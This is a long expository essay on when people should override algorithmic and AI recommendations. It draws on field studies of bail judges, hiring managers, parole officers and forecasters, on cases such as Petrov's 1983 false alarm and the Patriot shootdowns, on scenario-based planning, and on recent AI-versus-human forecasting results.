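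A weather forecaster learns in a kind environment. She predicts whether it will rain tomorrow, finds out the next day, and does this hundreds of times in a climate that changes slowly. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is a New York physician of the early 20th century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Because his predictions kept coming true, he grew more confident in a skill he didn't have.

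The official's environment is wicked in several ways. She and the system learned from outbreaks of other diseases. The result of her decision will take weeks to appear and will also depend on the weather and how cautious people become. Like the physician, she will change the outcome she is trying to predict. If the hospitals cope after a closure that made no difference, she may trust the next recommendation more than she should.

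Prompt, accurate feedback seems the most promising way to improve people's use of advice, although the experimental evidence for it is weak. Decisions under deep uncertainty lack such feedback, and training exercises can't fully replace it. For example, a health ministry could have officials practise with an AI system on 50 past influenza seasons and tell them the result each time. The officials would learn when to trust the system about influenza, but they might also come to trust it more about a virus on which it had never been tested.

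She could get prompt feedback on parts of the forecast. If the system also predicts how many patients the hospitals will admit each day, she can compare the predictions with the admissions every morning. A week of large errors would give her, before Friday, a good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence that the rest is right, because a model can predict the rise in admissions accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if the schools closed.

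## Field studies of overrides in courts, hiring and business

Many organisations record what an algorithm recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. Researchers use these records to test whether overrides improve decisions in ordinary work, where the stakes are real and no experimenter has planted the errors. The main difficulty is that the decision often determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

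### Outcomes that nobody observes

In much of the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score that predicts pretrial misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or being arrested again. The court finds out whether the prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved.

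Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of the same people. Nine of those 70 committed misconduct, as did three of the ten whom only the judge released. Nobody knows how the ten whom only the algorithm would have released would have behaved, because the judge detained them. The algorithm's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 9 in 80 (about 11%), if all ten had behaved well, to 19 in 80 (about 24%), if none had. The judge's overrides did harm in the first case and a lot of good in the second.

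In half of the overridden cases, the judge's decision makes it impossible to observe the outcome that the override formula requires. If she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can identify a particular defendant whom she detained needlessly.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem in a study of a large mid-Atlantic city. They examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 18% of all cases.

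The city suited the study for two reasons. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers knew what the judges were supposed to predict. The judges also worked in rotation, so a defendant's judge depended mostly on when the arrest happened. Assignment was therefore close to random, and the judges saw similar defendants on average.

The method has four steps:

1. **Match the release rate.** A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct even if she predicts it well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores.
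2. **Estimate misconduct below a cutoff.** If one judge released everyone with a score below some cutoff, the court would learn how that whole group behaved. Because the judges saw similar defendants, the same rate would apply to the others' defendants too. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
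3. **Repeat for other cutoffs.** This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in the judges' range.
4. **Subtract.** For judge $j$, the effect of her overrides is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the algorithm's estimated rate when it releases the same share.

For example, the estimated misconduct rate for defendants whom the algorithm would release, about 84% of the total, was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share with a misconduct rate of 16% would have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. If a judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them, her $\Delta_j$ is zero, so leniency alone doesn't count as poor prediction.

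On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release. That last estimate is the least certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

The overall figures suggest how judges could do worse than chance. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. This 9% is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change it a lot. Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more incidents in total, about 14.7 per 100 defendants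 instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free.

The method depends on extending a line beyond some of the data, but the main result holds up. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did worse. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

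A trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness is unlikely to explain the judges' poor results, because the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer. The judges might have had other aims, such as racial fairness, even though the law didn't allow them to pursue these. About a third of them did produce smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

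### What the better judges did with private information

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience made no measurable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

To find the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's release decisions using the facts the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, while the others did worse than theirs, much as Goldberg's clinicians did worse than formulas fitted to their own judgments. The difference therefore seems to come from private information that the algorithm lacked.

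The pretrial report contained some of this information. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. The weaker judges were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic facts, especially race.

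The better judges were also more likely to require treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or supervision before trial, and less likely to set money bail. Treatment and supervision may prevent misconduct, so the better judges' advantage may come partly from helping defendants behave well, not only from predicting who would. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot recommend treatment or supervision.

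The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. The fall came from the weaker judges, while the better judges' release rates did not measurably change. Non-white defendants' chances of release fell by 10 points, while white defendants' chances hardly fell at all.

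A judge who has just heard about a murder may mistake the news for relevant information that the algorithm lacks, much as the sociologist could mistake a cold for a broken leg.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received a risk score and a recommendation in some cases but not in others. The judge could require cash bail or grant a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying. The results are interim and cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total.

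The researchers considered two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then committed misconduct, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well with a signature bond. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but randomisation let them compare the two groups.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number $N$ would behave well with a signature bond. Randomisation makes $N$ about the same in both groups. Without the score, the judge grants 750 signature bonds, and 600 of those defendants behave well and 150 badly. The judge also refuses a signature bond to $N - 600$ defendants who would have behaved well, so the total number of mistakes is $150 + (N - 600)$. With the score, the judge grants 740, and 600 of those defendants behave well and 140 badly, so the total is $140 + (N - 600)$. $N$ cancels when the totals are subtracted, so the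 judge makes about ten fewer mistakes with the score.

In the real trial, the score did not significantly change the number of mistakes. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had. About a quarter of defendants had to post cash bail either way. The score therefore seems to have changed some individual decisions without making the judge harsher, more lenient or more accurate overall.

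No defendants in the trial had their bail set by the algorithm alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have done. They still found that it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. When they counted only violent crime as misconduct, the algorithm would also have made more mistakes in total. They got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to make the decisions from the same facts. That result is weak evidence about newer models, and the researchers told Llama 3 to avoid both kinds of mistake without saying how to weigh them.

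### How both results can hold

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, which tests how well each ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations as they stood, so their test also depends on the threshold at which the system recommends cash bail.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released.

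| Who decides | Detained | Misconduct missed | Needless detentions | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Algorithm with its own threshold | 37 | 9 | 26 | 35 |
| Algorithm detaining as many as the judge | 25 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The algorithm ranks defendants slightly better than the judge does, so it makes fewer mistakes than the judge when both detain the same number of people, but more when it uses its own, harsher threshold.

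The algorithm in Dane County was harsh in this sense, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime. If roughly the same share would have done so had everyone been given a signature bond, the algorithm must have recommended cash bail needlessly for at least 31% of all defendants, and the judge must have required it needlessly for at least 20%, however well either predicted violence. Much of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from requiring cash bail less often.

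Whether the harsher threshold is a mistake depends partly on values. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did better if a needless cash bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. For someone who thinks a missed violent crime is more than about three times as bad as a needless cash bail, the data don't clearly show whether the judge did better.

The two courts also used different scores, and their judges may have differed in skill. The city's 62 judges varied widely, and the judge in Dane County may have resembled the better ones. The findings are therefore compatible. Most judges in the city ranked defendants worse than their algorithm did, while the recommendations in Dane County were harsher than the judge's decisions and no more accurate. A court that wanted to automate bail would need evidence about how well the algorithm ranks defendants,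 and someone with the authority would have to choose the threshold.

### A recommendation as protection from blame

Neither study shows why judges follow recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges there already had access to each defendant's risk level, which was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no new recommendation for high-risk defendants, and officials calculated risk the same way as before.

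Judges decided these cases in a few minutes by telephone. Before the change, they released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points, while the share for high-risk defendants hardly changed.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Officials classed defendants with 13 risk points as moderate-risk and those with 14 as high-risk. Judges heard only the level, so two very similar defendants could sound quite different. Being just below the line raised the chance of a lenient decision by 6.5 percentage points before the law changed and by 12.7 afterwards. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the lenient-decision rate among defendants with 14 risk points, which was 16%.

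Some of this increase may not be due to the recommendation, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To correct for this, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who received the same recommendation. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the change and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases.

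She also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needed an algorithm to see that these people were low-risk, so the rise is a further sign that information was not the reason.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. In her model, judges weigh the blame they would face if a released defendant committed misconduct against the burden to them of detaining someone. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge would face 100 units of blame if she released him and he committed it. Releasing him therefore carries an expected blame of 20. If money bail has an even chance of keeping him in jail, and detaining him would be a burden of 30 units to her, the expected burden of money bail is 15, so she sets it. If a recommendation to be lenient reduces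 the potential blame from 100 to 60, the expected blame for releasing him falls to 12, and she releases him even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

The results fit this account but don't prove it. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. She cites New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Kentucky's judges may also have changed their decisions because they thought elected lawmakers had the right to set policy. Or they may have done so because they had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

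Evidence from elections supports the idea that public scrutiny matters. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright suggests that fear of blame could also explain why judges became harsher after hearing about a violent crime.

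If this explanation is right, holding people accountable for their decisions can weaken their veto. If the hospitals filled up, the health official would face criticism for having followed the forecast, and probably harsher criticism for having rejected it. She may therefore accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong, so her acceptance would be weak evidence that she believed the forecast.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

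Employers face a version of the courts' problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire anyone they wanted.

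Because the firms introduced the test at different places at different times, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. The researchers also looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired an applicant rated yellow while one rated green was available. Given similar applicants, managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

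It is usually impossible to observe how long a passed-over applicant would have stayed, but managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired them later. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them. This is good evidence that the exceptions shortened employment on average, but keeping workers longer is only one aim of hiring, and a simpler one than employers usually have when they choose a senior manager or a researcher.

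Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Jason Abaluck and colleagues, who found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat. They also cite Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline does not apply to them, but they may also be overconfident about their own care.

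### Faulty scores in child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have given. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault in their study *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

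The researchers recalculated the scores and found that the workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. This held even when departing from the score required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the allegation and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

Participants in the cockpit simulations also had better evidence in front of them, but they often followed the computer. The difference may be partly because call workers already had to read the allegation and the family's history as part of their job, whereas checking the gauges was extra work for participants who had a computer to do it. Real stakes may also have made the call workers more careful.

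The study is limited because the recalculated score was still only the model's estimate of the risk, so a worker who agreed with it could still be wrong about the child. The workers' choices show that people can override scores made wrong by a software fault, but not that they would notice when a model working as designed got a family's risk wrong.

People don't always resist faulty advice. Albright cites research by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl on cases in which officials made arithmetic mistakes when applying the sentencing guidelines. The mistaken recommendations, whether too high or too low, still changed the sentences that judges gave.

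### Parole officers who chose stricter supervision

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports a more favourable result from Georgia, where parole officers decide how closely to supervise people released from prison. Each person's risk score determines which of three levels is recommended, and officers can choose a different one. The researchers treated officers as randomly assigned and compared cases near the scores where the recommended level changes.

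In one study, people reoffended less when officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended. Of these people, 55% were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the recommendation. Choosing more lenient supervision than recommended had no significant effect.

But closer supervision might reduce reoffending no matter who receives it. Showing that the officers chose well would require evidence that the people they selected benefited more than others with the same score would have. The lenient overrides are more encouraging, because officers saved time without a detectable rise in reoffending, though a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

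### Sales forecasts and products with little history

Sales forecasts avoid most of the selection problem because a company can compare actual sales with both the computer's forecast and the planner's. The only sales it can't observe are those it lost by running out of stock.

In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast from past sales, and planners could adjust it. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments helped less often than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

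The size of an adjustment may roughly indicate the reason for it. A planner who knows that a supermarket will promote a product next month has good reason to make a large change, while someone who changes a forecast from 100 to 103 probably has no such information. If so, a company could reject small adjustments and lose little, but it would also have to stop planners from inflating their adjustments to get them accepted.

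Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested overrides in a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, published in *Management Science* in 2020. A data-driven tool recommended which products to stock, and the researchers compared profits when merchants could and could not override it. Overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for products in the growth stage, when sales are rising and there is little past data for a tool to use.

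The merchants may have known, for example, that a recent car model was selling well and that its owners would soon need replacement parts. The tool could not infer this from past sales of those parts. For older products, the sales history already contained most of the relevant information, and the merchants' changes mainly made decisions worse. The retailer could have earned more by allowing overrides only for growth-stage products than by allowing all of them or none.

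### From thousands of cases to one

Overrides helped when people had specific, relevant facts that the machine lacked, when a fault had corrupted its output and they could check the case themselves, or when the machine had little history to learn from. Even under these conditions, overrides did not always help. For example, the weaker judges saw the same pretrial reports as the better ones but used them badly.

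The health official meets the last condition, since the system has no history with the new virus. But she has less reason to trust her own judgment than the merchants had with new products. They had watched many earlier products succeed or fail, and probably knew a good deal about what made sales grow, whereas the virus is as new to her as it is to the system.

She also can't easily tell which of these groups her decision belongs to. She might compare it with overrides of systems that have little data, which helped the retailer, or with overrides made soon after alarming news, which the weaker judges got wrong. The average result for either group applies to her decision only if she is facing a similar case in the ways that matter, and under deep uncertainty nobody knows which similarities matter.

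Even a long record may not settle whether a particular person should have a veto, and the official will decide whether to close the schools in this outbreak only once. The judges in the bail study decided about 600 cases each on average, but Angelova and colleagues say their estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how each judge performed. They estimated that about one judge in ten beat the algorithm, but could not say with confidence which ones.

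Other regions whose officials made different choices about the same virus might provide only a limited comparison, because there would be few of them, they would differ in many ways besides their policy on schools, and infections would spread between them. The bail study worked because dozens of judges saw similar defendants and releasing one defendant did not usually change how another behaved.

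## Cases in which no reliable probabilities existed

A single well-documented case can show what information a person had that the machine lacked, how long they had to act, and what else they could have done, but it cannot show how often overrides help.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember decisions for their outcomes. Nuclear warning is an extreme example. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have a perfect record. The US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that over 18 months American warning systems had produced about 150 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation, but hardly anyone knows the names of the officers who rejected them.

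### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. It rated the warning's reliability as high. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the system's command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. American missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need much of that time to decide whether to retaliate. About five minutes after the first alarm, Petrov reported that it was false.

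Petrov later explained his reasons to the journalist David Hoffman, who retold the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made no sense as the start of a war. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new and had little history, like the car-parts retailer's tool with growth-stage products. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because they could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after the satellites did.

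The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches, and engineers later rewrote the software that should have filtered it out.

Petrov's reasoning resembles the broken-leg argument, because engineers had built the system to detect launches, not to judge whether an attack with five missiles made military sense. But his theory could have been wrong. Soviet leaders in 1983 also feared a small, sudden strike on their command centres, and five missiles would have been less surprising as the start of such a strike.

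Petrov described his decision to reject the alarm as partly a guess, and told the BBC in 2013 that the odds had been about even. Rejecting the alarm was still defensible at those odds. Wrongly confirming an attack might have led his superiors to start a nuclear war. If he had dismissed a real attack, ground radars would have detected the missiles minutes later, leaving Soviet leaders less time to respond. His decision therefore depended on which mistake he judged to be worse, as well as on how likely he thought an attack was.

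Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, considered the incident the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no single officer could have started one, because retaliation required confirmation from several independent sources. Both can be partly right, since a false confirmation from Petrov would have made mistaken retaliation more likely but not certain.

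### The Patriot crews

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it heading straight for the battery. The operators, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply.

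The battery's operators knew very little beyond what the screen showed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, they lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The inquiry also found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The operators' training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

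On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter, killing the pilot, Nathan White. The system had misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reports that when a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire without a separate order. The operators could in principle have vetoed the launch, but they didn't realise that this was their last chance to do so.

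The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in a 2005 report that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but that the war in Iraq had been very different. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the computer mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. Operators who had practised mainly against missiles would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms.

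The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators would also need much deeper training, because people who mostly watch an automatic system don't develop the skill to overrule it.

Petrov was in a better position to doubt a machine than the Patriot operators were. He had a theory of what a real attack would look like, and a second set of sensors would soon show whether he was wrong. The operators had one screen and about a minute, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. It would be unfair to conclude from their trust in the machine that they lacked Petrov's good judgment.

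A theory about the enemy can also lead people to reject accurate data. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members who were expecting an attack reported that it was descending towards them. Like Petrov, they interpreted the evidence according to what they expected the enemy to do, but they were wrong. The health official can't tell from these cases whether her own theory about children and the virus will turn out to be right.

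### Certainty on the planners' screens

Most officials have more time than a missile crew, so they can consider how much to believe a forecast and how to present it to others. In *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, Leonardi and Leavell (2026) compared two regional planning organisations in the western United States that used the same AI simulation tool, UrbanSim. The tool simulates choices such as where households will move and what developers will build, and uses them to predict a policy's effects 20 years ahead, down to individual plots of land.

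The researchers use the term "artificial certainty" for the illusion that people can definitively know a complex and inherently uncertain future. UrbanSim encourages this illusion because its pictures of speculative scenarios look as polished as its pictures of fairly reliable predictions.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation at the two organisations, which it calls Ocean and Mountain. Ocean's planners showed the public as much detail as possible, including 3D graphics, emphasised the model's sophistication, and spoke of its predictions as things that "will happen". Mountain's planners used ordinary charts and graphs and left out much of the detail. They used UrbanSim alongside other tools, and kept discussions of what residents wanted separate from the modelling.

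At Ocean, members of the public became emotionally immersed in the pictures and began to treat them as reality. They thought they could see the future for themselves and felt little need for planners to interpret it, and the planners lost influence. At Mountain, people continued to treat the model as an abstraction and thought they needed planners to turn their hopes into a plan.

This is good evidence that experts can make the same tool seem more or less certain by how they present it. It is weaker evidence about why the planners at Ocean lost influence, because two organisations in different places differ in many ways besides their graphics. Leonardi and Leavell also did not test which region made better decisions, and it is too early to do so because the forecasts cover 20 years.

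Mountain's approach also has a drawback, because its planners limited the public's part in the modelling and decided how much detail people should see. This kept the uncertainty visible, but it also protected the planners' position and would have made it harder for residents to challenge an assumption. Showing people the assumptions, and how much the results change with them, would address the illusion without asking anyone to defer to the planners.

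Even a forecast that comes true may not show that the model was right. *How the map becomes the territory* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2024) discusses the Black–Scholes formula for pricing financial options, which was inaccurate when it appeared in 1973. As traders began to use it, their trades brought prices closer to its predictions. UrbanSim could have a similar effect. If it predicts that a district will grow and planners build a road there, the road may attract the new residents.

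### Running a plan through many futures

Planners can also use a model without asking it for a single prediction. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method called robust decision making, which looks for plans that work acceptably in many different futures. It has five steps:

1. The people responsible list some plans, what they want to achieve and what they don't know.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times. Each run is a different future, with its own combination of values for the uncertain quantities. Nobody has to assign the futures probabilities.
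3. Analysts search the results for a few conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They revise the plan to protect against those conditions, then run it again.
5. When no plan does best on everything, they show the decision-makers what each plan gains and gives up, and leave the choice to them.

A small version for the outbreak needs only three futures:

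| Plan | Children spread the virus, and closure keeps them apart | Children spread the virus, but closure sends them to their grandparents | Children rarely spread the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the schools open | Hospitals overflow | Hospitals overflow | Hospitals cope, no schooling lost |
| Close for six weeks | Hospitals cope, six weeks lost | Hospitals overflow, six weeks lost | Hospitals cope, six weeks lost |
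| Close with paid leave for parents, test families, and reopen after a week if children rarely spread the virus | Hospitals cope, six weeks lost | Hospitals cope, six weeks lost | Hospitals cope, one week lost |

The system recommends the second plan. That plan fails if closing schools sends children to their grandparents, and it wastes five weeks of schooling if children rarely spread the virus. The third plan revises the second to fix both weaknesses. It costs more because of the leave and the tests, and it assumes that a week of testing will give a reliable answer. The official still has to decide whether the protection is worth the money.

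Planners used the method on a much larger scale for the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. David Groves and colleagues at RAND describe the work in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013). With the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river, they tested how its existing management would perform in more than 20,000 futures. The futures varied in water demand, reservoir rules and river flows, with the flows based on past measurements, tree rings and climate models.

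One sign of failure was Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. Analysts found that two conditions accounted for most of these failures: an average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year over the whole period, and an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The Colorado River had averaged about 15 million acre-feet a year over the previous century, so the existing approach was vulnerable to any lasting decline. Planners could see this without agreeing on which climate model was right.

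The planners then tested ways to reduce the risk. From more than 150 proposals, they assembled four packages of measures such as conservation, reuse and desalination. One favoured technically proven, reliable measures, and another favoured those that used less energy and did less environmental damage. A third combined the measures in both, and the fourth included only the measures that appeared in both. The planners did not choose among the packages, because the choice between a more dependable supply and less damage to the river depends on what people value.

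The dry conditions were plausible. From 2000 to the early 2020s, the river's flow averaged roughly 12.5 million acre-feet a year, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet. But the drought had already lasted more than a decade when the study appeared, so a simpler method might also have identified these conditions.

Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues tested part of the method experimentally in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017). Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as a set of scenarios or as a probabilistic forecast. Both groups explored the available strategies in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were more likely to choose one that did well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

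The experiment shows that scenarios change what people choose. Whether the choices were better depends on how much someone should care about the worst cases, which is also where maxmin and regret differ from other rules. Researchers can compare each choice about a made-up fishery with every future in the model, but a real river will have only one future, which will take decades to unfold.

Robust decision making also requires judgment about facts. A plan that fails in 30% of the simulated futures doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of failing, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate. Adding more dry futures would raise the percentage without making drought any more likely. If the official's analysts leave out the possibility that the virus spreads mainly through care homes, running the model 20,000 times won't reveal it.

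### Forecasting tournaments

If AI systems could forecast unprecedented events well, the official might rely on their probabilities instead of testing plans against many futures. Recent results favour AI much more than those of even a year earlier. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs the contest over about four months and publishes new questions each week. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

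One AI victory in the Cup could be partly luck. A season has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, and two people finished ahead of the best AI in the previous season. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answer the same questions. The organisers choose the bots by their results on other questions and hide the professionals' forecasts from them. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

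$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave an event a 75% chance, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots would score about −22.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0 against the professionals. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that they averaged −1.25 over 99 questions (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26, which is like giving an event 74.8% when the professionals gave it 75%. The large human lead of 2025 has gone. Neither 2026 difference was statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. Individual professionals did somewhat better than the team scores suggest, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

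A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time.

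Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in the benchmark rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research shows that teams usually do better. The company also points out that one AI model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

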